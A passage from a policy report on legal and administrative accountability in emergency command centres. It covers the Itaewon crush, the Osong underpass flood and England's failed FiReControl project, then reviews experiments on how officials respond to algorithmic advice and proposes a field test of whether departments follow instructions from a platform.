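A Beijing official who misses a deadline can lose marks and perhaps a promotion. After a disaster, courts and inquiries examine what each official knew and what the law required them to do. None of the failures described here depended on a decision by AI. In the crowd crush that killed 159 people in Seoul in 2022 and the flooding of an underpass in central Korea in 2023, people took the calls, watched the screens and chose the response. In England, a project to build a national system of fire control rooms collapsed before it was finished.

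These cases are useful because the agencies that knew about a danger had very different legal powers to deal with it, as do the agencies around a command centre. However, the cases cannot show how a court would treat bad advice from software.

### What each agency knew in Itaewon

On 29 October 2022, Halloween crowds packed a narrow, sloping alley in Itaewon, a nightlife district in Seoul's Yongsan ward. The celebrations had no organiser, so it was nobody's job to submit a safety plan. Police and local officials had nevertheless expected more than 100,000 people, according to a police-led investigation described in ABC News' *South Korean court acquits former police chief over deadly crowd crush*.

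The Yongsan ward office knew a crowd was coming but had little capacity to monitor it at night. 최 (2026) explains in *이태원 참사 4년…서울시·자치구 대응 어떻게 달라졌나* that outside office hours, the ward's duty room doubled as its disaster control room, and staff watched for emergencies alongside their other tasks. Like other Seoul wards, Yongsan also had a camera control room, where operators could watch a street and telephone the police but could not send officers or close the street themselves.

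More than three and a half hours before the disaster, an emergency caller warned the police that people might be crushed to death. Ten more calls followed. Officers had the power to close the alley or make people walk through it in one direction. A special commission created by parliament to investigate the disaster published interim findings in October 2026. *We Might Be Crushed to Death* (Park, 2026) reports that the commission concluded the police sent nobody in response to any of the 11 calls, although they had previously said that officers attended four. Of the 120 officers the commission counted in the area, 49 were narcotics detectives and none belonged to a crowd-control unit.

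The police twice asked the fire service for a joint response before the crush. Fire staff rang the callers, heard that nobody needed an ambulance and closed both requests. That was sensible if the only question was whether anyone needed medical help, but the callers were reporting a danger that had not yet injured anyone. After the crush, the fire service took 58 minutes from the first call to activate its emergency rescue control centre, according to the commission.

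The interior ministry, which coordinates disaster response, was also slow, taking 43 minutes to recognise what was happening and report to its minister. 이데일리's *이태원 특조위, 출범 2년 만에 낸 '빈손 보고서'…유족들 '분통'* (2026) records complaints that the commission's interim report mostly repeated known facts. The next day, however, 이데일리 reported that the commission had seen signs that the ministry put off acting on a presidential instruction for 55 minutes to avoid being designated the lead ministry. If this is right, officials delayed coordinating the response because doing so would have made them accountable.

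Korea already had a national disaster radio network for this kind of emergency, completed in 2021 at a cost of about 1.5 trillion won. Police officers, fire crews and local officials could join a shared channel by pressing a button. Within a week of the crush, an interior ministry official acknowledged that agencies had used the network among their own staff but had not made proper use of the shared channel.

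The shared channel went unused, as Dehradun's waste module did, but in an emergency. Using it might have helped after people fell, when the police failed to clear a way for paramedics. It probably would not have prevented the crush, because the police had received the warnings by ordinary telephone hours earlier.

### The verdicts of 2024

Prosecutors charged 23 defendants, including two companies. The Seoul Western District Court ruled in the cases against the main public officials on 30 September and 17 October 2024. The table lists what the main defendants could have done and how the court ruled.

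| Defendant | Means of reducing the danger | First-instance result |
|---|---|---|
| Chief of Yongsan police station | Plan for the crowd and deploy officers | Three years in prison |
| Head of the station's emergency-call room | Send patrols and raise the alarm | Two years in prison |
| Chief of the Seoul police | Send units from elsewhere in the city | Acquitted |
| Two officers managing the Seoul police control room | Alert superiors and request support | Acquitted |
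| Head of Yongsan ward | Make a plan, warn people and ask the police to act | Acquitted |

A third officer from the Yongsan station received a suspended sentence. The court held that the three could have prevented the crush or reduced the number of deaths if they had prepared properly, supervised other officers and quickly alerted others to the danger (Kim, 2024, *South Korean court gives prison sentences to 3 police officers*). The court found that the crowd in the alley was foreseeable and rejected the idea that the crush was a natural disaster.

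The same court acquitted the ward head and three of her officials. According to Lee (2024), in *Ex-police chief jailed for 3 years over deadly crowd crush in Itaewon*, the law did not then list crowd crushes among the disasters local governments had to prepare for, and no rule required the ward to write a safety plan for an event without a host. The court also thought a ward office probably had no legal right to control or break up a crowd.

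The court had reasons to acquit the ward head besides the ward's lack of power, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Itaewon Tragedy Poor Response' Park Hee-young, Yongsan District Mayor, Acquitted*. Prosecutors had accused the ward head of failing to run the disaster control room properly. The court found that the ward owed only an "abstract duty of care", had trained its night staff to use the duty-room manual, and had not performed especially badly compared with other wards. A ward that had ignored its own manual might therefore have fared worse in court, even with the same limited powers.

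The Seoul police chief had far more power than the ward head and was also acquitted. Prosecutors failed to prove that he had breached his duties or that his conduct was connected to the deaths. The case against him was harder to prove because he was further removed from events in the alley. A station's call room receives warnings about particular streets, whereas a city's police chief mostly receives reports and forecasts from subordinates.

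Private decisions had also made the alley more dangerous. A temporary wall beside a hotel had narrowed it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *The long road from a dark alley* (2024) reports that the court fined the hotel's owner and two tenants for illegal extensions but cleared them over the wall because they may not have known it crossed the boundary.

The National Assembly voted 179 to 109 to impeach the interior minister, but the Constitutional Court rejected the impeachment in July 2023. The court reasoned that he could hardly have taken precautions against a danger that officials had not anticipated at an event with no single organiser. It attributed the disaster to many factors, including the lack of guidance on such events, according to JURIST's *South Korea top court rules against impeachment of minister* (2023).

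This is a clear case of the problem of many hands. The Constitutional Court's explanation may be accurate, but if a guideline was missing, some official had failed to write it. The district court later found that a station chief could have foreseen the danger. The two rulings can be reconciled, since a local officer knows an alley better than a minister does, but together they left no one at the coordinating level of government legally at fault.

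### Discipline, audits and doubtful records

Some officials who avoided prison still lost their jobs. The Seoul police chief was out of his post by June 2024, four months before his acquittal, after disciplinary action over the crush (BBC's *Seoul police chief acquitted over Halloween crush*). The Yongsan chief and the head of the call room were dismissed that autumn (Asia Business Daily's *Dismissal of Former Yongsan Police Chief Im Jae for Poor Response*). An employer can discipline someone for poor work without proving beyond reasonable doubt that it caused a death.

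A government audit of the national police, the Seoul city government and Yongsan ward went further in October 2025, leading to action against 62 officials. Asia Business Daily's *No Security Deployed in Itaewon Due to Presidential Office Rally Management* reports that, according to the audit, crowd control was lacking because commanders had concentrated officers on rallies near the presidential office, which had moved to Yongsan earlier in 2022.

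The convicted station chief had the authority to deploy police in Itaewon, but decisions about rallies affected how many were available. He could still have asked for more officers or closed the alley with those he had, so the audit does not clear him. But it suggests that the trials placed too much of the blame at station level. Elish describes a more severe form of this problem, in which an operator takes the blame for a system's failure.

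Investigators have struggled to reach more senior officials. In 2025 the special commission twice asked the police for files on people they had investigated but not referred for prosecution. Asia Business Daily's *Itaewon Special Committee Requests Seoul High Court to Postpone Trial* reports that the police refused, citing government legal advice that the commission's founding statute did not entitle it to the files. This is also withholding, but from the body investigating the police rather than from a platform.

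The commission also asked the Seoul High Court in July 2025 to postpone the appeals of both police chiefs and the ward head until it finished its work, which it expected to do in June 2026. It had still not finished in September 2026, when the government extended its term by a year. By then the commission had reached a formal conclusion in only one case that it had opened itself, recognising a trader who had helped with the rescue and later died of trauma as the 160th victim (장 (2026), in *이태원 특조위 조사기한 1년 연장…“새 각오로 진상규명 임하겠다*).

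A separate team of prosecutors and police closed that month after 14 months' work and three indictments (안, 2026, *14개월 수사도 빈손인데… 이태원참사 유족들 “수사 공백” 우려*). 이데일리 reported that the team decided not to charge Seoul's mayor with negligence. The team charged the former chief of Yongsan fire station in April 2026, reversing an earlier decision. Asia Business Daily's *Itaewon Disaster Joint Investigation Team Indicts Former Yongsan Fire Chief Without Detention* lists camera footage among the new evidence.

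Footage matters here because several officials falsified or destroyed their own records. The Seoul Western District Court convicted three police officers over the deletion of intelligence reports about Halloween (JURIST, *South Korea court convicts 3 former police officers for deleting evidence*, 2024). The same court gave the former director of the ward's health centre a suspended sentence for misstating when he reached the scene (Financial News, *Manipulation of Arrival Time in Itaewon Disaster*, 2025). These cases, along with the disputed police responses to the 11 calls, strongly support keeping logs where the agency under investigation cannot edit them.

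### What Korea changed

Korea has since given local governments some of the duties that the district court could not find. The government made crowd crushes a legal category of disaster on 16 July 2024. Since 2 October 2025, heads of local governments have been responsible for safety inspections and safety orders at large gatherings, according to Busan Metropolitan City. National law now requires them to make a safety plan when a local festival has no clear organiser.

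Seoul and Yongsan changed their own rules earlier. A city ordinance of December 2022 requires the mayor to plan with the police and the wards for certain gatherings, including those likely to attract at least 100,000 people in a day. Yongsan's ordinance of July 2023 covers some events that have no organiser and at which more than about 1,000 people may gather at once, but the ward head decides whether a plan is necessary. 최 reports that in May 2023 the ward opened a disaster control room that operates around the clock, with eight dedicated staff replacing the night duty officers.

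These changes would weaken the ward head's 2024 defence in a future trial. The ward now has specific duties, and its staff can no longer say they were watching for disasters between other jobs. Seoul has also introduced AI that estimates crowd density from camera images. The software shows information and triggers warnings, and officials decide how to respond. Its alerts would make it easier to prove what officials knew and when.

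The division of power has changed less. The Seoul ordinance only lets the mayor ask the police to restrict movement and the metro operator to run trains through a station without stopping. If a ward's software detected a dangerous crowd at 20:00 and the police declined to close the street, the ward could prove that it had asked but could not close the street itself, because it has no officers of its own.

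### The Osong underpass

The Osong flood more closely matches the underpass example used throughout this report. On the morning of 15 July 2023, the Miho river broke through a temporary embankment near Cheongju, in North Chungcheong province, and filled the Gungpyeong No. 2 underpass within minutes, killing fourteen people. Builders had removed part of the permanent embankment for a bridge project.

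Responsibility for the site was divided between public bodies. A national construction agency had commissioned the bridge. The city was in charge of maintaining that stretch of the river, and the province managed the underpass and could close it. The following account of the warnings comes from the government inspection that reported two weeks later and from press coverage of the morning.

1. At about 04:10, the regional flood control office issued a flood warning for the river.
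2. At about 06:30, it telephoned a district office in Cheongju to say that the river had reached a critical level. The district told the city, but the message did not reach the province.
3. Shortly after 07:00 and again just before 08:00, callers alerted the police. The second asked them to close the underpass. Inspectors found that officers did not go there, although the police system recorded the calls as dealt with.
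4. At about 08:00, a firefighter at the embankment reported that the river was about to overflow. The fire service told the city, but its commanders did not send more people or equipment.
5. At about 08:40, water poured into the underpass, which was still open.

Provincial officials later explained that their procedure was to close the road once the water in the middle of the underpass was 50 centimetres deep, and that the road had been clear until the embankment broke. That rule would have worked for rain collecting slowly in a dip, but water from a burst riverbank arrives without that gradual warning. Even an automatic barrier following the same rule would probably have closed too late, and a sensor on the river would have been more useful than another camera in the tunnel.

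Inspectors referred 36 people for criminal investigation and sought discipline for 63 officials across the agencies. The first convictions concerned the embankment. The construction site manager was sentenced to seven and a half years in prison, and the head of the supervision team to six years. Appeal courts reduced the terms to six and four years, and both sentences became final in 2025.

Prosecutors moved more slowly against the heads of public bodies. In January 2025 they charged Cheongju's mayor and the former head of the national construction agency under a law on serious accidents. They did not charge the provincial governor, although the province ran the underpass. The case against the mayor concerned the city's duty to maintain the embankment, and prosecutors found no comparable defect in the province's management of the underpass. By then they had charged more than 40 people.

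The Osong case therefore only partly supports the idea that whoever controls the road is blamed. Investigators did pursue provincial staff, but prosecutors treated the failure to close the underpass and the condition of the embankment as separate matters, with different people responsible for each. Thompson recommends describing failures this narrowly, and doing so produced clearer cases than asking who was responsible for 14 deaths. It left the breakdown in communication harder to prosecute, because nearly everyone in the chain of messages had told somebody.

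The important warnings arrived by telephone, and the people who received them passed them to the wrong body, recorded them as closed or judged them insufficient, so better radios would not have solved the problem. A shared channel would have helped only if provincial staff had been listening and someone had asked them directly to shut the road.

### England's regional fire control rooms

England's FiReControl project failed because the agencies it was meant to connect did not want it. Launched in 2004, it was to replace the control rooms of 46 local fire and rescue services with nine regional centres sharing one computer system. Any centre could have taken over another's calls during a major flood or terrorist attack. The system did not rely on AI, but staff would have used it to answer emergency calls and send engines, so it would have had more authority than a platform that only shows information.

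The government department responsible for local government cancelled the project in December 2010. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government, estimated in 2011 that the project had wasted at least £469 million. The first estimate of the total cost had been £120 million. Eight of the nine new centres stood empty, and the department was still paying for them.

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which questions officials about the NAO's findings, gave a convincing explanation that autumn. The department had tried to impose a national system on locally accountable services "without sufficient mandatory powers". It had also excluded them from decisions about the buildings and software, even though they could have been left with long-term costs they had not agreed to pay.

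The local services had good reasons to be wary. A fire authority would still have had to answer to its residents if an engine arrived late, even though staff at a regional centre would have dispatched it. Its crews would also have had to adopt common working methods so that any centre could direct them. Those methods might have improved national resilience, but chief fire officers had little reason to accept them from a department that had not shown that the system worked.

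Poor management made matters worse. The department built the centres before the software was ready and gave the main contract to a company with no direct experience of supplying the emergency services. Consultants filled more than half of the project team's posts. Even willing fire services would therefore have had no finished system to use, so local resistance was not the only cause of the loss.

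The committee complained that nobody had been held accountable. The department's most senior official, who answered the committee's questions, had started the job only weeks before the cancellation. The contractor paid the department £22.5 million in a settlement, a small fraction of the loss. Parliament had exposed the failure, questioned officials and judged the failure harshly, but it could not discipline civil servants who had moved to other jobs.

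The government then offered fire services about £80 million to improve their own control rooms, often in partnership with neighbouring services, so each service kept its control-room function. This suggests that the services objected less to sharing technology than to losing control of it.

### Whether liability follows the power to act

The Itaewon verdicts suggest that if courts punish those who had the legal power to act, a command centre that monitors every street but cannot give orders may escape liability. A city might then prefer to limit its platform to showing information, even where letting it assign tasks would save lives.

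The evidence supports a weaker version of this rule. Legal power helps explain why the court convicted police officers and acquitted ward officials. It does not explain the acquittal of the Seoul police chief, who had plenty of power, or the decision not to charge the governor in the Osong case. Knowledge, a specific duty and a provable link to the harm also mattered. These were criminal cases, but the 2025 audit shows that governments can discipline city and ward officials who had no power to disperse a crowd.

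A serious objection is that courts can find a duty to warn. The district court convicted the Yongsan officers partly because they did not alert others quickly. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the court also decided that the Seoul police chief had not breached his duty to issue a warning, which implies that he had one. But both examples involve police officers with powers of their own, so they do not establish that a municipal camera operator has the same duty.

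English civil law strengthens the objection. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), an ambulance took about 40 minutes to reach a woman having an asthma attack. The Court of Appeal held that the ambulance service owed her a duty of care once it had accepted the call. Its assurances mattered because her doctor would have arranged other transport if told of the delay. A command centre that tells a caller "we have closed the road" could similarly become liable if the road is still open, even though closing it is a job for the police, whereas it would be harder to sue if it had promised nothing.

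Causation would still be difficult to prove. Suppose a camera operator in Yongsan had seen the crowd at nine o'clock and failed to report it. The operator's lawyer could argue that another warning would have changed nothing, because the police had already received several and sent nobody. One agency's failure to respond would then help excuse another's failure to warn. Legislators could close this gap by requiring control-room staff to pass on serious warnings and making failure to do so a disciplinary offence, whether or not the police would have come.

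## What experiments show about officials given algorithmic advice

Many rules, including the human-oversight duties in the EU's AI Act, rely on a person who can overrule the system. Unlike the trials over Itaewon and Osong, experiments can show whether officials notice when a machine is wrong, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. In most of these experiments, a predictive model or a language model gave advice and a person decided. In one, in Peru, software assigned work to officials.

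Seattle's fire department already uses AI to prompt dispatchers during emergency medical calls, with the dispatcher's judgment as the safeguard. In The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls* (2026), an assistant chief says that the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority". That statement doesn't show how often dispatchers reject a wrong prompt.

### Wrong advice and convenient advice

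Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. It can lead people to act on bad advice or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Most experiments test the first error, but an operator who sees only the footage that software selects is probably more likely to make the second.

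Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in the Netherlands, along with whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. They gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result, but people followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

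The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and found neither tendency. It took place soon after a childcare benefits scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert. The finding on automation bias means only that a machine's advice had no more influence than an expert's, and people could still have followed bad advice from both.

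Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found in *Just Like I Thought* that Dutch police officers trusted AI recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement. This selectivity limits the harm of bad advice, but also the benefit of good advice, which is most useful when the officer is mistaken.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in around 55% of cases, about equally often for both AIs. If people reject good and bad advice at the same rate, their independence doesn't correct the system's errors, though a manager might take the 55% figure as a sign that staff were thinking for themselves.

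### Caseworkers and chatbots

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make errors harder to spot. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues tested this in *LLMs in social services* (2026) with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. The 31 people in the control group worked alone, while the other 94 saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers set between 53% and 100%.

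Caseworkers in the control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. The best chatbots, which made at most two wrong suggestions, raised this by 27 percentage points. On questions for which the researchers had prepared a wrong suggestion, seeing it lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 38%. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, by about two-thirds, so knowing enough to answer correctly did not reliably protect caseworkers from a wrong suggestion.

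The same caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%. Their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They therefore needed a way to tell which suggestions were wrong, and simply telling them to trust the chatbot less would be a mistake.

Citations may not protect people from wrong AI advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians were right on their own and the model was wrong, they resisted 92% of the wrong answers that had no supporting citation but only 35% of those that had one. The citations may not explain the whole difference, since the wrong answers that had them may also have been more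 plausible. Still, a city shouldn't assume that an AI agent is safe because it quotes the operating procedure.

### Officials doing their real jobs

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) describes an experiment on real cases, where caseworkers have more at stake than in a test. It covered 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers at public employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg between October 2013 and February 2014. An algorithm predicted how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, and caseworkers saw the prediction for a randomly selected half of the cases. The aim was to direct help towards people at risk of long unemployment.

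Caseworkers were more likely to schedule a second meeting within a month with job seekers whom the algorithm expected to find work soon, and those people left unemployment faster. Arni and Körtner attribute the caseworkers' choice to fear of blame, since a supervisor may conclude that a caseworker did too little if someone with a good prediction is still unemployed months later.

The experiment did not measure this motive directly, but the explanation fits the results. If it is correct, predictions could skew priorities in command centres. Suppose a platform predicts that one blocked drain will take two hours to clear and another ten days. A manager worried about missing the predicted time has more reason to rush to the first drain, even if the second floods more homes.

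Advice can also improve decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found that access to a risk score led American child-protection investigators to provide more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk. Access changed little for the other children, and later reports of maltreatment fell. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

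Officials can sometimes detect a machine's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-maltreatment hotline where a glitch had produced incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information to judge by, which an operator with one grainy camera picture may lack.

Officials who overrule an algorithm may be wrong to do so. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it on bail, and that most of these decisions were no better than random. A city therefore can't tell whether its operators were right to reject advice by counting how often they do it.

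The evidence closest to emergency dispatch comes from ordinary records, not an experiment. *Between compliance and complexity* found that dispatchers used a system that assigns ambulances automatically less as events became more complex. This may be sensible if the system handles complex events badly, but a city that buys such software for disasters could find that dispatchers use it mostly for simpler events.

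### When software assigns the cases

In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied 95 legal analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, who handled 1,405 cases against companies in late 2023. Managers assigned cases to some analysts. For the others, an optimisation program assigned the cases itself, rather than just giving advice, using the cases' complexity and deadlines and each analyst's capacity. Separately, the researchers randomised which cases carried a suggested completion date.

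Analysts finished roughly 40% of cases on time when managers assigned them, and about five percentage points fewer when assignment was automatic. Suggested dates raised timely completion by about four points, mostly for cases that managers had assigned. Fines and appeals did not change noticeably, so there is no evidence in the records that the slower analysts were working more carefully.

The likely reason is that managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts, whereas the program had little information about individual strengths. The agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the program. A cross-agency platform would usually have even less information about a department's crews. This is a good argument for having the platform assign a flooded street to the drainage department but letting the department choose the crew, much as Rio's refuse company chooses its own trucks.

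The Peruvian result does not show that officials disobey software. The analysts all worked for the agency that assigned the cases, and their job was to process them.

### When review becomes nominal

Control room operators have limited time to overrule a machine. In a hypothetical centre, an operator on an eight-hour shift has six hours for alerts after breaks, handovers and other calls. Twenty alerts per shift concern real events, and each of these takes four minutes to report to an agency and record. This leaves four hours and 40 minutes to work out which alerts are real.

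Looking at the live picture and replaying the recording, as a proper check requires, takes 40 seconds. For comparison, the Los Angeles caseworkers who saw chatbot suggestions took a median of 37 seconds per question.

| Share of alerts that are false | Alerts per shift | Time available to check each one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 168 seconds |
| 90% | 200 | 84 seconds |
| 95% | 400 | 42 seconds |
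| 98% | 1,000 | 17 seconds |
| 99% | 2,000 | 8 seconds |

Review becomes nominal when just above 95% of alerts are false, at 420 alerts per shift. At 98%, an operator who checks each alert properly will get through about 480 of the 1,000 alerts and miss about half of the real events. If the operator clicks through everything instead, the log will still show that a human reviewed every alert. Accuracy figures won't reveal this, because someone who dismissed all 1,000 without looking would be right 98% of the time.

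The operator also has less time to check each alert during a storm than on average. If half of the 400 alerts in the 95% row arrive within one hour, the ten real events among them take up 40 minutes, which leaves 20 minutes to check 200 alerts, or six seconds each.

More staff would help. Two operators could almost manage the load at 98%, and four could manage it at 99%. The city could also raise the threshold for an alert, but it would then miss more real events.

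Real officials may respond to time pressure by deferring to the software. *Routinized Deference* (2025) argues this about American child protection, using national data from 2010 to 2023. After agencies adopted screening algorithms, the number of investigations did not rise, and the share in which investigators confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. The paper interprets these results as a loss of capacity among front-line staff, but it infers their deference from case outcomes rather than from direct observation of their decisions.

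Practice alone may not solve the problem. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. A better approach is to test people and software together. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State News, 2025) reports that researchers recommend doing this with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. A command centre could insert recordings of known events among the real alerts and count how many of the recorded events its operators catch, as airports do with images of fake weapons in baggage scans.

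Without such a test, human review can protect the people who bought the system more than the public. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that human review lets governments and vendors promote an algorithm's strengths while deflecting criticism of it. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm's objectivity but answered criticism by calling it only a "second opinion". A city that cites human review as a safeguard should at least publish the number of alerts per operator and the share of test events that operators caught.

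### Whom the public blames

Elish warned that operators may take the blame for failures they could hardly prevent. Most experiments on blame measure how members of the public judge an official or an organisation, not how a court or an employer would judge an operator.

In one set of American experiments, participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Across two samples totalling 2,765 people, participants blamed the judge slightly more for following an algorithm's advice (by 9% of the scale) or overruling it (by about 6%) than for deciding alone. In a third sample of 1,423 people, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant. Following the advice did not protect the judge from blame, and some participants seemed to think that a judge who relied on it had neglected the job.

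Officials may expect more protection than this. Arni and Körtner cite research by Albright suggesting that judges follow algorithmic recommendations on bail because doing so shields them from blame if a defendant reoffends. If the American participants are typical, the public would blame those judges more than they expect, though their superiors might not.

Public bodies don't seem to escape responsibility by using AI. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that they did not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. But they assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside firm had. This is worrying because command centres usually buy their software from integrators,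 so a city that chose a bad supplier could face less criticism than if it had written the same bad software itself.

However, in eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the organisation responsible, because they saw less prejudice behind the decision. These results may differ from the other findings because of the setting or the questions asked. Prejudice is also unlikely to explain much of the public's reaction to a late ambulance.

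People may blame a machine more when an official delegates the whole decision to it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) cites several studies in which people blamed autonomous systems more than systems that relied on human input. Blaming the machine does little for accountability, since it can't answer to a council.

None of these experiments varied the number of agencies involved. The closest is a German survey experiment in which 2,277 people judged mayors and municipal service units after a service had improved or declined. They consistently held the service units highly responsible. They held mayors less responsible, but more so when the service had improved than when it had declined. If this carries over to a coordinating platform, residents would mostly blame the department whose crew failed to arrive. That blame might be misplaced if the platform had sent the crew elsewhere.

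### A direct test of obedience

Survey participants know that a bad choice will not cause real harm, such as a flooded street. The experiments in Fribourg, Peru and American child protection involved real consequences, but each concerned officials working on their own service's cases. None tested whether a police sergeant would follow instructions from a municipal control room, or whether the sergeant would respond differently if the sender held a higher rank. The Los Angeles caseworkers answered their 45 questions without working a night shift or dealing with repeated false alarms. *Value alignment in the public sector* (2026), a trial registered in June 2026, examines how management style and the way AI is presented affect officials' decisions, but it also uses online scenarios.

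A direct test could begin with low-risk jobs such as blocked drains and broken street lights. The platform would send each job to the department's duty officer by one of three routes, chosen at random:

1. The department's own control room sends it.
2. An operator at the command centre sends it.
3. The platform's AI sends it without an operator's approval.

The wording, deadline and urgency would stay the same, and the message would state truthfully who sent it. Comparing the first two routes would show how officers respond to an order from outside their department, and comparing the second and third would show how they respond to a machine. Most existing experiments test only the machine's influence, so researchers could mistake a dislike of outsiders for a dislike of AI, or miss it.

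Researchers would record whether the officer accepted the job, refused it with a reason or ignored it. They would also use vehicle locations to see when a crew arrived, and inspect the site afterwards, because a department could accept jobs without doing them. To detect a rise in the completion rate from 60% to 70%, they would need about 360 jobs per route, and more if jobs handled on the same shift are not independent, as is the case in practice. Running the test for six months would show whether officers became more or less compliant with experience.

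Some jobs should belong to a different department, so that the right response is to refuse them and explain why. A department that accepted even these jobs would be following instructions without providing much of a safeguard.

We know of no published experiment of this kind, though one may exist. Running one would require departments to let outsiders measure how often they ignore requests, and the police in particular may refuse. Waste and street lighting are easier places to start because both often answer to the same municipality as the command centre. For the same reason, success there would not prove that the police would comply.
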